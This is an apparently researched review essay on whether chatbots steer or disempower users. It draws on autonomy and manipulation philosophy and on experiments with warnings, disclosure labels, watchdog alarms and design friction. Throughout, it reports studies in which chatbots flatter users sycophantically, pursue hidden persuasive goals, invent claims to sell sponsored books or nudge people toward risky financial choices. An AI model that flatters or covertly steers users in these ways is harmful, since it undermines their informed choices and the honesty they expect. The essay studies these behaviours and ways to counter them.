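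Charmaine's use of AI shows how ambiguous a chat log can be. Based on her requests, a classifier might label her as someone who repeatedly lets AI decide what she says to her colleagues, but she would say she has learned to communicate and earned more money. Sharma and colleagues accept that neither deferring to an adviser nor losing a skill is necessarily disempowering. Few people, for example, are worse off because they navigate by GPS instead of the stars. Whether Charmaine's emails are more like GPS or the comment about the forest depends on what she wanted to say, which the log may not contain.

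The rates are also less precise than they look. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" rating counted as close enough when the human chose "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that if the model had wrongly rated just 2% of the moderate cases for actions as severe, that would account for all the severe cases it reported.

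Outsiders have had little chance to check this. Anthropic later ran a pilot in which independent researchers studied data on how people use Claude, but they saw only aggregated results, not the conversations themselves.

It is also unclear whether the problem is growing. Moderate and severe potential became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because Claude changed, users became more willing to discuss private matters, or different people started leaving ratings. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance, so the rates from December 2025 may not describe current models.

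### Is the control an illusion?

In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots only appear to give users a lot of agency. People can ask almost anything in their own words and request a new answer if they dislike the first. But a chatbot usually gives one polished reply, where a search engine would list several sources. The reply leaves out some views with no sign that they are missing, and users can't trace how the system arrived at it.

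According to Ghosh and colleagues, the format also discourages disagreement. A chatbot often ends a reply by offering several next steps, so users feel they are directing the conversation, but it rarely suggests that they might dispute what it has just told them. Users who want another perspective have to know that one is missing and work out how to ask for it.

Their paper bases its argument on other people's research rather than a new experiment. Still, some of the evidence on writing supports the argument, since a biased assistant changed the topics people wrote about even though most of them felt in charge.

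The ethnography supports the argument only in some cases. Lila fits it well, since she treated ChatGPT's version as the standard and kept revising towards it. Teddy does not, because he went to a competitor when he was dissatisfied. Koh used a chatbot to question experts instead of simply deferring to them. Ghosh and colleagues compare chatbots with search engines, but a list of search results might not have helped Koh, who had not known what to ask.

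Ghosh and colleagues also count the power to shape how AI is developed and used as part of agency. Participants largely agreed with them on this point. People who felt much more capable in their own lives still felt powerless over the technology and did not think that using a chatbot gave them a say in it.

Many users were not deceived about the answers either. Sal and Dagmar knew that chatbots make things up and used them anyway. They valued what they could do with the answers, and even an incomplete answer can help a person do something she couldn't do before. The argument therefore applies more strongly to control over what a chatbot says than to control over one's life.

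An illusion seems most likely where people have no independent way to check the result. Liam could see whether his door worked, but Angela had no similar way to check whether her chatbot had been fair to the partner she left. Relationships were also the subject on which Sharma's classifier most often found a potential for disempowerment.

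## Does feeling free show that a choice was one's own?

Someone who says a choice was her own may mean that nothing influenced her without her knowledge, or that she stands by the choice whatever influenced it. The first is a claim about causes, and psychologists have tested how accurately people make such claims. The second is about what she values, and philosophers have debated such claims for decades. Angela, who credited a chatbot with helping her leave her partner, could be wrong about how much it influenced her and still be right that leaving was her own decision.

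### How well people know what moved them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a test in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused a choice and instead give a plausible-sounding reason, much as an onlooker would.

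Ben Newell and David Shanks dispute this reading in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). Shoppers probably went from left to right and compared each pair with the one before, which favored later pairs. If so, position affected their choices only by changing how good each pair seemed. A shopper who said that the last pair seemed best was reporting her reason correctly, but didn't know why it seemed best. Similarly, a reader in the e-book experiment could truthfully say that she picked the book that sounded most interesting, without knowing that the chatbot had made the other four sound dull.

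Reports also get better when people give them sooner. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud during a task describe their thoughts more reliably than people who explain themselves later. This is a reason to give more weight to the interviews in which writers watched a replay of their session than to a questionnaire at the end of a study.

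Some people even defend choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, a failure researchers call choice blindness. Some explained their choice by citing a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

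The effect isn't limited to faces. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a political survey and then asked them to explain their views. The voters corrected at most 22% of the altered answers. Similarly, people approved AI paragraphs that made their politics sound more extreme, but they could compare the AI's paragraph with one they had written themselves.

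Choice-blindness experiments may exaggerate how little people know about their decisions. Most participants have no strong feelings about a stranger's face, and some may notice that something is odd without saying so. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe carefully how they had decided. Participants detected 80% of the swaps involving those choices. So people can often know more about their choices than they usually do, but chatbot users seldom have a trained interviewer to help them.

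People also tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. One participant in the scenario interviews reasoned this way about a slanted answer about an election, expecting supporters of the other party to believe and share it. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) suggest this happens because people check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts, where they find no trace of it, but judge others by their actions.

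A person who says "it wouldn't work on me" may be right, since some people are harder to influence than average. It is also unclear whether people misjudge the effect on themselves or on others. Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton (2004) found that people estimated fairly well how much others' attitudes had changed but underestimated the change in their own, whereas some other studies suggest that people mainly exaggerate the effect on others. Either way, people's belief that they are immune to influence is poor evidence that they were not influenced.

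### Steered and feeling steered

Whether a chatbot steered someone and whether she felt steered are separate facts, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Felt steered | Did not feel steered |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | Readers who suspected the persuasive bookshop chatbot and mostly named the right books; companion users who protested at a clingy reply but stayed longer. Evidence: fair | Investors who sent a letter that the assistant had quietly altered; writers who took up a biased assistant's topics; most readers in the persuasive bookshop. Evidence: good for groups, poor for individuals |
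| Not steered | The roughly one in ten readers who reported bias when the shop did not actively persuade; ChatGPT users who suspected paid answers before the ad test. Evidence: weak | People who took advice from a neutral agent and raised no suspicion. Evidence: weak |

The strongest evidence is for steering that people don't feel, but it comes from comparing groups, so it doesn't show which individuals were steered. A reader who noticed nothing and bought a sponsored book could belong in either cell on the right, because she might have picked it anyway.

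Yang's investment experiment comes closest to placing individuals in the table. Each participant asked for a cancellation before the assistant wrote something else, so there was a record of what they wanted. Sabour and colleagues also recorded people's preferences before the chat, but they waited for participants to bring up hidden motives instead of asking about them. An experiment that recorded preferences beforehand and asked about hidden motives before the debriefing could fill the top row properly.

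The bottom row is harder to fill because conversations without any steering are hard to find. The bookshop's search page still listed sponsored books first, and no outsider could check what shaped the ChatGPT answers that users distrusted. Even the neutral agent in Sabour's study moved people to harmful options in more than a quarter of financial decisions. There is hardly any evidence about how often people are right to feel unsteered in everyday use, where nobody knows what they would otherwise have done.

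### What makes a choice one's own

Suppose we did know that a chatbot had steered someone. Whether the choice was still hers depends on what autonomy requires.

Philosophers have used ideas from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a paper about free will, to explain autonomy. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. Frankfurt uses the term second-order volition for a person's desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves her to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. Frankfurt writes that the addict can meaningfully call the craving "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). A companion app user who keeps answering messages while wishing she could stop is in a similar position.

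A willing addict is glad to have his craving. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt's view is that the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but still lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on. He would have taken the drug even if he had wanted to resist the craving. So it is important if a user says she is happy to stay in the chat, but we would also want to know whether she could have left if she had wanted to.

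On this kind of account, a user's report is strong evidence, because she is saying which of her desires she wants to act on, and nobody is better placed to know that. The shoppers with the stockings were instead asked to identify a cause. But a chatbot could influence the higher desire as well. If months of its praise have convinced someone that she wants to be a person who asks her chatbot about everything, her desires will agree with one another, but the chatbot may have produced that agreement.

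*The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin, 1981) deals with this by adding a condition on how the endorsement arises. A person is autonomous when, after critical reflection, she identifies with the influences that motivate her, and when that process of identification itself meets certain standards. Dworkin later called the second requirement procedural independence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains that reflection must be free from obstructions such as psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning.

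A user can confirm only one of Dworkin's two conditions for autonomy. She can say that she identifies with her reasons, but she can't rule out that someone manipulated her reflection, because she would say the same if they had done it skilfully. We also can't use Dworkin's account to judge whether a choice was autonomous until we have decided what counts as manipulation. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some cases meet both conditions and still aren't autonomous.

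In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman looks instead at the history of a desire, and mainly at whether the person accepted how it developed. Mele quotes Christman's conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Either the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or she would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must also be at least minimally rational, which for Christman mainly means free of obvious inconsistencies.

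Without the condition about history, anyone whose desires fit together perfectly would count as autonomous. Christman points out that conditioning can produce such desires, and that a person's whole life can be coherent because others have manipulated it. But the account also allows for unusual tastes. Christman writes that, whatever process one thinks destroys autonomy, one can imagine somebody who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. The man who let Day lead their conversations and the people who wanted a very strict coach may be everyday examples.

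The timing of a user's claim that she chose freely therefore matters. If she doesn't yet know about a hidden goal, she has not considered how her desire arose, so her claim is weak evidence that the choice was her own. It is strong evidence once she knows, as long as she can still think clearly about it. The interviews in which researchers opened Day's files come close to this test, but the researchers asked participants how they now saw the conversations, not whether they would have resisted.

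The test also demands a lot of self-knowledge. Christman's later paper *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* addresses the worry that such accounts seem to assume more of it than most people can achieve. The findings on choice blindness strengthen that worry. A person may sincerely say that she would not have minded how a desire arose but be mistaken.

Relational accounts start from the complaint, recorded in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that theories of autonomy neglect people's relationships and their dependence on others. Many philosophers reply that social ties are compatible with self-government, and that other people often help someone become autonomous. Some go further and hold that autonomy partly consists in a person's standing among others. Marina Oshana, for example, imagines a woman who willingly gives up her profession to live in complete subservience.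 The woman endorses her life on reflection, but Oshana argues that she isn't autonomous, because other people control whether she could live differently.

On Oshana's view, a user's report carries the least weight, because no feeling can show how much power she has. We would need to know whether Angela has anyone else to ask for advice, and whether the people who wanted GPT-4o had any say over its removal. The risk is that outsiders will overrule contented users based on their own idea of a good life. It seems better to treat a lack of alternatives as a reason to look more closely at what a user says than as proof that she is mistaken.

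### When steering is manipulation

Dworkin's condition needs an account of manipulation, and philosophers have offered several that would classify chatbots differently.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally influencing a person's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how she decides, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. The vulnerability can be a bias that most people share or something personal, such as the sleepless user's fear of losing her job. Familiarity also helps to hide influence, because once people are used to a device, they notice only what they are doing with it. Daily users of a chatbot would therefore be less likely to notice how it presents things.

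On this account, influence that someone openly discloses isn't successful manipulation. Susser and colleagues explain that a person who knows about an influence can consider it like any other fact. They suspect that an obvious guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence. A system without intentions could be a tool for manipulation but not a manipulator, so unplanned flattery would not count as manipulation, however much it swayed people.

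Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that the account makes manipulation depend on how the victim reacts. I think most readers would find this the most damaging objection.

If manipulation must go unnoticed, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride to sell him a more expensive car manipulates him only if the customer doesn't see through it. The salesman does exactly the same thing either way. By this definition, the chatbot in the e-book experiment would have manipulated the readers who noticed nothing but not those who grew suspicious and bought the book anyway. Klenk adds that such a definition invites people to blame victims for being inattentive.

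Robert Noggle's account faults manipulation for what it does to a person's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, and that manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A chatbot that invents a book's reputation gives the reader a false belief, and one that dwells on small flaws in rival books draws the reader's attention away from what matters.

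On Noggle's original account, manipulation doesn't have to be secret. A person may know that an advertisement is trying to frighten her and still end up more afraid than the facts justify. Nagging is harder to explain on this account, because a parent who finally buys a child the phone may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 version covers such cases by treating manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, which includes giving in against one's own better judgment.

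For chatbots, the more serious difficulty is whose standards apply. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) treats Noggle's account as depending on the influencer's own view of what is faulty. On this account, a salesman who sincerely believes in a useless remedy isn't manipulating anyone when he praises it. It is doubtful that a language model has such a view, and if it doesn't, only the people who instruct or train it can manipulate in Noggle's sense. According to the Stanford entry, other philosophers would say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely like manipulation.

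Michael Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons she has for doing so. *Rethinking Manipulation* uses the term "indifference" for this, because Klenk's earlier term, "carelessness", suggested laziness rather than scheming. A manipulator may plan carefully and even tell the truth, but would have used a different method if it had worked better.

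Influence can meet this definition even when it is openly disclosed. In one of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert called Zaire sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Similarly, a "Sponsored" label doesn't mean that a chatbot is designed to give the reader good reasons.

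The definition still mentions an aim, but *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) argues that technology can manipulate people even if it has no intentions, as long as its influence isn't accidental. When developers train a chatbot on users' ratings, nothing in the process checks whether its praise gives people a reason to believe it. Klenk's account is therefore the best suited to sycophancy, which can arise without anyone intending it.

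The main drawback of Klenk's account is that it covers too much. It implies that parents who distract a toddler from a puddle are manipulating the child, and apparently so is anyone who wears a smart suit to an interview without caring what the suit shows about them. Klenk accepts this by treating "manipulation" as a neutral word and leaving open when it is wrong. That is consistent, but it means that calling a chatbot manipulative would not, by itself, be a criticism.

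This does not settle whether manipulation takes away autonomy. Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be fully autonomous while being manipulated, and that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming it does. Sarah Buss, whom the Stanford entry discusses, points out that manipulators usually leave the choice to their target, and that people accept a good deal of manipulation, for example in romance. The entry also gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be helping her carry out her own decision, though an honest way would be better.

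### The reader who kept the sponsored book

A reader whose chatbot steered her to a sponsored novel might keep the novel rather than trade it for a dollar, and still keep it after learning about the sponsorship.

On Frankfurt's view, the choice of book is probably her own, because she wants to read it and is content to act on that wish. But few people have a second-order volition about a novel, so she may be less like the willing addict than like someone who has never considered whether she wants to act on her desire. Her first decision fails Dworkin's test if the chatbot manipulated her, since she could not reflect independently on descriptions that it had slanted. Her second decision does better, but only to the extent that learning the truth corrected the effect of those descriptions.

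Under Christman's test, the participant can be glad to have the book and still object to how she came to want it, though she may not have separated the two herself. Her choice to keep the book rather than take a dollar shows only that she was glad to have it, because the study gave her no chance to approve the sales talk. If she says that she would have gone along with it anyway, we have little reason to doubt her after one short chat. Christman warns that fierce conditioning can make people identify with a desire even after they learn its source, but this worry is more realistic for a companion someone has talked to for years.

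On a relational account, her autonomy depends partly on the conditions in the shop. She could refuse the book without penalty, which counts in favour of her autonomy. But she had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, and everything she knew about the alternatives came from the seller's chatbot. In a real shop she could ask a friend or read a review.

The accounts of manipulation agree about her first choice but not about her second. On Susser and colleagues' account, the influence was hidden until the researchers revealed it. But they add that telling someone about manipulation doesn't neutralise it, because she also needs to understand who is doing it, how, and why. If the reader knows that the book was sponsored but not that the chatbot had talked down rival books, part of the influence is still hidden.

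Noggle's account raises a different problem, because people can keep a false belief even after they discover that a salesman planted it. The customer may still think the novel has a great reputation after learning that the shop's chatbot made that up. On Klenk's account, nothing she does later affects whether the chatbot manipulated her. That seems right insofar as the shop shouldn't escape criticism just because she turned out to like the book.

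So it is fairest to say that the shop manipulated her and that she may now have made the choice her own. How sure we can be that she has made it her own depends on why she kept the book.

People tend to defend choices they have already made. In an experiment by Jack Brehm (1956), women rated household appliances, chose between two of them, and then rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. Johansson and colleagues later found that people who were given the photograph they had rejected, and accepted it as their choice, came to prefer that face. By the time our reader learns the truth, she has chosen her book and refused money for it, so she has two decisions to defend.

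M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that part of Brehm's result could be a statistical artefact. People's ratings are imprecise, and their choices reveal which item they preferred all along, so their second ratings will move towards their choices even if choosing changed nothing. A review by Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman (2021) found that choosing still changes preferences in experiments designed to avoid this problem. Early studies probably overestimated the effect.

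Loyalty to an earlier decision can't explain all the results of the bookshop experiment. After the debriefing, more readers gave up their book if a chatbot had persuaded them than if they had used the search page, though both groups had a choice to defend. Information about the steering evidently changed some minds. We can't tell whether those who kept their book were standing by their earlier decision or had judged the book afresh. A better test would cancel their first choice, give them honest descriptions of all five books, let them choose again, and compare their choices with those of readers who had never spoken to the chatbot.

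Defending a choice doesn't always make it less one's own, either. People often come to embrace decisions they first made by chance, such as taking up a career because a friend had applied. If the reader enjoys the novel and would choose it again on fair terms, it hardly matters that she once had to justify it to herself.

### What users' feelings still show

Users are unreliable judges of what caused their choices, but they know other relevant things, such as whether they agreed to a certain kind of influence. A member of r/changemyview may be unable to say how much an invented life story swayed her, but she knows she never agreed to take part in an experiment. A company also can't assume that agreement to one kind of influence covers others, since someone who asks a chatbot to push her to exercise hasn't asked it to push her about politics.

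Manipulation can also insult a person without harming her. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect people's dignity and autonomy, and because it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives than they do. The first reason applies even when the outsider chooses well. According to the Stanford entry, Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation is insulting because manipulators use a person's own ability to reason to serve the manipulators' aims.

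Susser and colleagues quote Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment, even though a decorator might do it better, because he wants the result to reflect his own taste. A chatbot that secretly steered him towards better furniture would deprive him of a choice he valued. His resentment on finding out would not mean he had misjudged his interests, because one of them was to choose for himself.

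Feelings of betrayal are evidence about trust for the same reason. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, and those terms partly depend on what each side has led the other to expect. Customers expect a salesman to favour his own goods, but they may expect something else from an assistant that remembers their worries and calls itself helpful. Only they can say what they took the assistant to be, but their feelings can't show whether the company encouraged that expectation.

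Finally, people have to notice an influence, or hear about it from someone, before they can object to it. A user who feels pushed can argue, complain or leave, even if she is wrong about how the push worked. Users who don't complain may approve, may not care, or may never have had the chance to form an opinion. Most readers in the persuasive bookshop noticed nothing to object to until the researchers told them about the influence.

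## Do warnings, labels and slower interfaces give users back control?

The bookshop experiment revealed the influence afterwards. Researchers have also tried to help people during the conversation, with warning labels, alarms, and obstacles that slow the chatbot down.

### A warning above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot. In this preregistered experiment, the researchers secretly instructed GPT-4o to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label during the eight-turn chat. Each of the other three saw a different banner above it:

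- The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The third repeated this warning and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and wellbeing.

The first banner had no measurable effect. The second and third, which were warnings, made people slightly more sceptical. Trust in the chatbot's morals fell by d = 0.18 with the second banner and 0.16 with the third, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A d of 0.18 means about 57% of the people who saw no label trusted the chatbot's morals more than the average person who saw the warning did. Each warning also lowered trust in its competence and ratings of its objectivity by 0.11, and made people a little less keen to use it again.

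Neither warning reliably changed what people thought about the conflict. With the two warnings, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09, which could be chance, and their willingness to make amends hardly changed (+0.06 and −0.01).

The gap between perception and influence may be narrower than the paper's title suggests. People's sense of being right fell by 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity, although only the second is statistically clear. The true fall in feeling right could be as large as 0.20, so the warnings may have had a small benefit that the study could not confirm. Even a fall of 0.20 would probably be less than half a point on the seven-point scale. By comparison, in Cheng and colleagues' earlier live chats, people with a flattering adviser felt about one point more in the right than people with a critical one.

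Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. Their results fit this idea, because people who saw a warning felt just as understood and cared for as people who did not. Users may also have thought the warning applied to others, or it may have given them a false sense of knowing how the chatbot works, which earlier research has linked to heavier reliance on AI advice. The experiment did not test these explanations against one another. A simpler possibility is that the warning gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot but not the other person's side of the quarrel, so they had nothing new to consider.

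### Naming the hidden goal

People seem to resist a chatbot's persuasion better when they know exactly what it is trying to achieve. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without a label, participants' attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label identifying it as AI, they moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their attitudes moved only 6.3 points, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative.

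The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a more detailed disclosure with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants had to read a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could click on a reply to see which phrase was manipulative, how the tactic worked and what goal it might serve. Beliefs in this group moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points in the group without the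 interface.

The people who had this help challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and about 40% of their messages showed no resistance. When they pushed back, they mostly argued with the content, refused a suggestion or asked for something more specific. Their intention to follow the advice fell less than their trust in the chatbot did.

Both studies measured beliefs straight after the chat. People who have just read that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may be reluctant to admit that it succeeded, so some of the apparent protection may reflect what they reported rather than what they believed. Still, the results differ markedly from those for weaker labels. The "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues tested had no clear effect on choices, and neither did general disclaimers for writers.

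One likely reason is that the successful disclosures were specific. People knew which position the chatbot would push or which phrase was pressuring them, so they could discount that part. A sycophantic chatbot is also harder to discount because it argues for something the user already wants to believe.

Specific disclosure requires information that users and outsiders usually lack. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. The DISARM interface took its tags from a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply. When its designers had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, the model's labels hardly agreed with those of two human coders, who agreed only moderately with each other.

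### An alarm during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* tested an alarm that works independently of the manipulative chatbot. A separate language model checked every exchange in the trip-planning and presentation tasks. When it detected a dark pattern, an animated dog beside the chat barked, and a message named the suspected pattern and asked the participant to reconsider the reply. Some participants could dismiss the message at once, while others had to type an answer before continuing.

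Two more groups had no alarm but read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand. One of these groups also had to write a manipulative message. Each of the five groups had 30 people.

| Help | Manipulative turns flagged | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alarm, dismissable | 4.3% | 53.7% |
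| Alarm, answer required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the fall to 53.7% is statistically clear. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot praised the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dismissable alarm.

Detection did not improve along with these decisions. No version clearly increased how often people flagged messages or how much manipulation they later estimated there had been. Flagging may be a poor measure of detection in the two groups with an alarm, because people have little reason to flag a message that has just set off the alarm. But that would not explain why their later estimates didn't rise either.

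The researchers had expected the alarm that required an answer to protect people best. Typing an answer may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but the groups were small and the two alarms' effects did not clearly differ.

The alarm also often went off in replies that were scripted to be harmless, about four times per person out of 28 replies in total. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they do not show whether people also became warier of good advice.

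It is debatable whether such an alarm gives users control. It changed people's choices, but they did not report being more aware of manipulation, and the researchers concede that the alarm is a second layer of persuasion. Because it has to process the whole conversation, they argue that it should run on the user's own device, although their prototype sent the text to a server they hosted.

### Slower chatbots

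Designers can also add friction, deliberate obstacles that make people do more of the work themselves. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six kinds of friction with an ordinary chatbot. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words, one with each of the seven chatbot versions and one without AI. They rated their sense of ownership of each text from 1 to 5, and later tried to recall what they had written and to pick out one of their own sentences from four options.

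| Friction | Rise in felt ownership | Memory of the text |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 | Better recall and recognition |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 | Better recall |
| Each reply is one sentence | 1.38 | Better recall and recognition |
| Replies are visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Better recall |
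| Users must draft their own answer first | 1.04 | No clear change |
| Replies are visible only while users hold down four keys | 1.00 | Better recall |

The ordinary chatbot scored only 2.00 for ownership, so these are large increases. But every kind of friction made the task harder and slower. Requiring a minimum prompt length more than doubled the average time from about three minutes, and all six versions took longer on average than writing without AI, which also produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall.

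Participants found some of the extra effort useful. One thought the chatbot's questions gave them directions for thinking, and another said that having to write long prompts led to better answers based mostly on their own thoughts. Others disagreed, and one complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Some also found ways to avoid the effort. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts.

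### Ownership is not the same as independence

Neither the friction study nor a larger experiment supports the conclusion that people who feel more ownership of a text have been steered less.

In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote essays about the four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot from the start. Another had a chatbot that began as a tutor and would write text only after the participant's essay contained a position and an argument for it. Text copied word for word from the AI made up 27% of this group's essays, compared with 47% in the ordinary chatbot group. Yet the two groups did not clearly differ in how much control or ownership they felt.

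The delay may have reduced copying, rather than the requirement to have an argument. In a third group, the chatbot began writing after a similar delay regardless of what the participant had written, and AI text made up 25% of the essays.

People can copy much less without feeling more ownership, and they can feel more ownership for reasons unrelated to steering. When Chen and Gero asked 24 participants what ownership meant to them, 17 mentioned how much of the work they had done themselves, and 14 mentioned whether the ideas were theirs. People can judge their own effort fairly well, but they are worse at judging where an idea came from, as the writers who used a biased assistant show.

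The chatbot that only asked questions, for example, produced the highest sense of ownership of the six, but a question such as "Have you considered the cost to small businesses?" can put a topic into an essay just as a suggested sentence can. A chatbot designed to promote a view could ask leading questions while the user still wrote every word. None of the chatbots in these two studies was designed to promote a view, so we don't know whether friction would make people harder to steer. It might help if writers wrote down their position before using the chatbot, because they could later check whether it had changed.

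### Seeing the strategy on demand

Yun and colleagues propose "translucent design", in which users can look at a chatbot's current strategy and memories when they want to, but don't have to see them all the time. Users could also set how much initiative the chatbot takes, for example by switching from a "coaching mode", where it leads, to a "listening mode", where it follows. The chatbot would treat its conclusions about users as provisional, and users could inspect and correct these conclusions and decide what it remembers between sessions.

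These proposals respond to complaints from Day's users. A memory control might also have helped the people in Yang's scenarios, where the conversation history interfered with their requests. But they would have to realise that the history was causing the problem before they thought of switching it off.

Transparency on demand has a similar weakness, because people must suspect something before they ask, and hardly any of Day's users seem to have guessed that it was following a written plan. The company must also be willing to disclose the real strategy. Some steering doesn't come from a strategy at all. For example, a model that learned to flatter during training may have nothing about flattery in its instructions.

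No one has tested the whole proposal, and Yun and colleagues say such controls still need testing. The DISARM interface comes closest, since participants could open the explanations whenever they liked. But they had to read the first notice, and the tags appeared automatically. The experiment doesn't show whether the optional explanations added anything. In 12 earlier interviews, people rarely used a panel that kept the full details beside the chat, and called the amount of information overwhelming.

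### What each intervention changed

A dash in the table means that there is no result for that outcome.

| Intervention | Noticing | Trust | Felt ownership | Belief or decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying the chatbot is AI | No clear change | No clear change | – | No clear change |
| Warning about sycophancy | Chatbot seemed slightly less objective | Slightly lower | – | No clear change |
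| Disclosure of goal and instructions | Chat seemed more manipulative | Chatbot seemed colder | – | Attitude shift about halved |
| Tags and explanations (DISARM) | Advice seemed more biased | Much lower | – | Belief shift 78% smaller |
| Dismissable alarm (*AI Watchdog*) | No clear change | No clear change | – | 54% of manipulative recommendations followed instead of 72% |
| Alarm with required answer (*AI Watchdog*) | No clear change | No clear change | – | No clear change |
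| Six kinds of friction | – | – | Higher | – |
| Writing help only after an argument | – | – | No clear change | Less AI text copied; effect on opinions unknown |

The interventions in the table can't be ranked because the studies used different chatbots and measures. The sycophancy warning lowered trust but did not reliably change what people thought of their conflict. The dismissable alarm changed decisions, though the study measured no rise in awareness. Companies should therefore not test a warning only by asking users whether they noticed it or trusted the chatbot less.

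### Changing the model instead

If a model flatters less, users don't have to notice the flattery or correct for it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend improving the model as well as testing warnings. A chatbot could offer several perspectives on a quarrel, or ask questions before taking the user's side. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between confidence and competence when people reason about moral questions with AI. They likewise call for "calibrated friction" in place of unconditional agreement.

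One simple change is to turn a user's statement into a question before the model answers. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that models are more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and that this change reduces sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The UK's AI Security Institute, which published the study, adds that models agree more when users sound more certain, for example when they write "I am convinced" rather than "I believe". The people who most need a second opinion may therefore be the least likely to get one. Users could rephrase their own messages as questions, but a company can do it for everyone, including people who have never heard of sycophancy. The study measured the models' replies, so it does not show how much people's decisions would improve.

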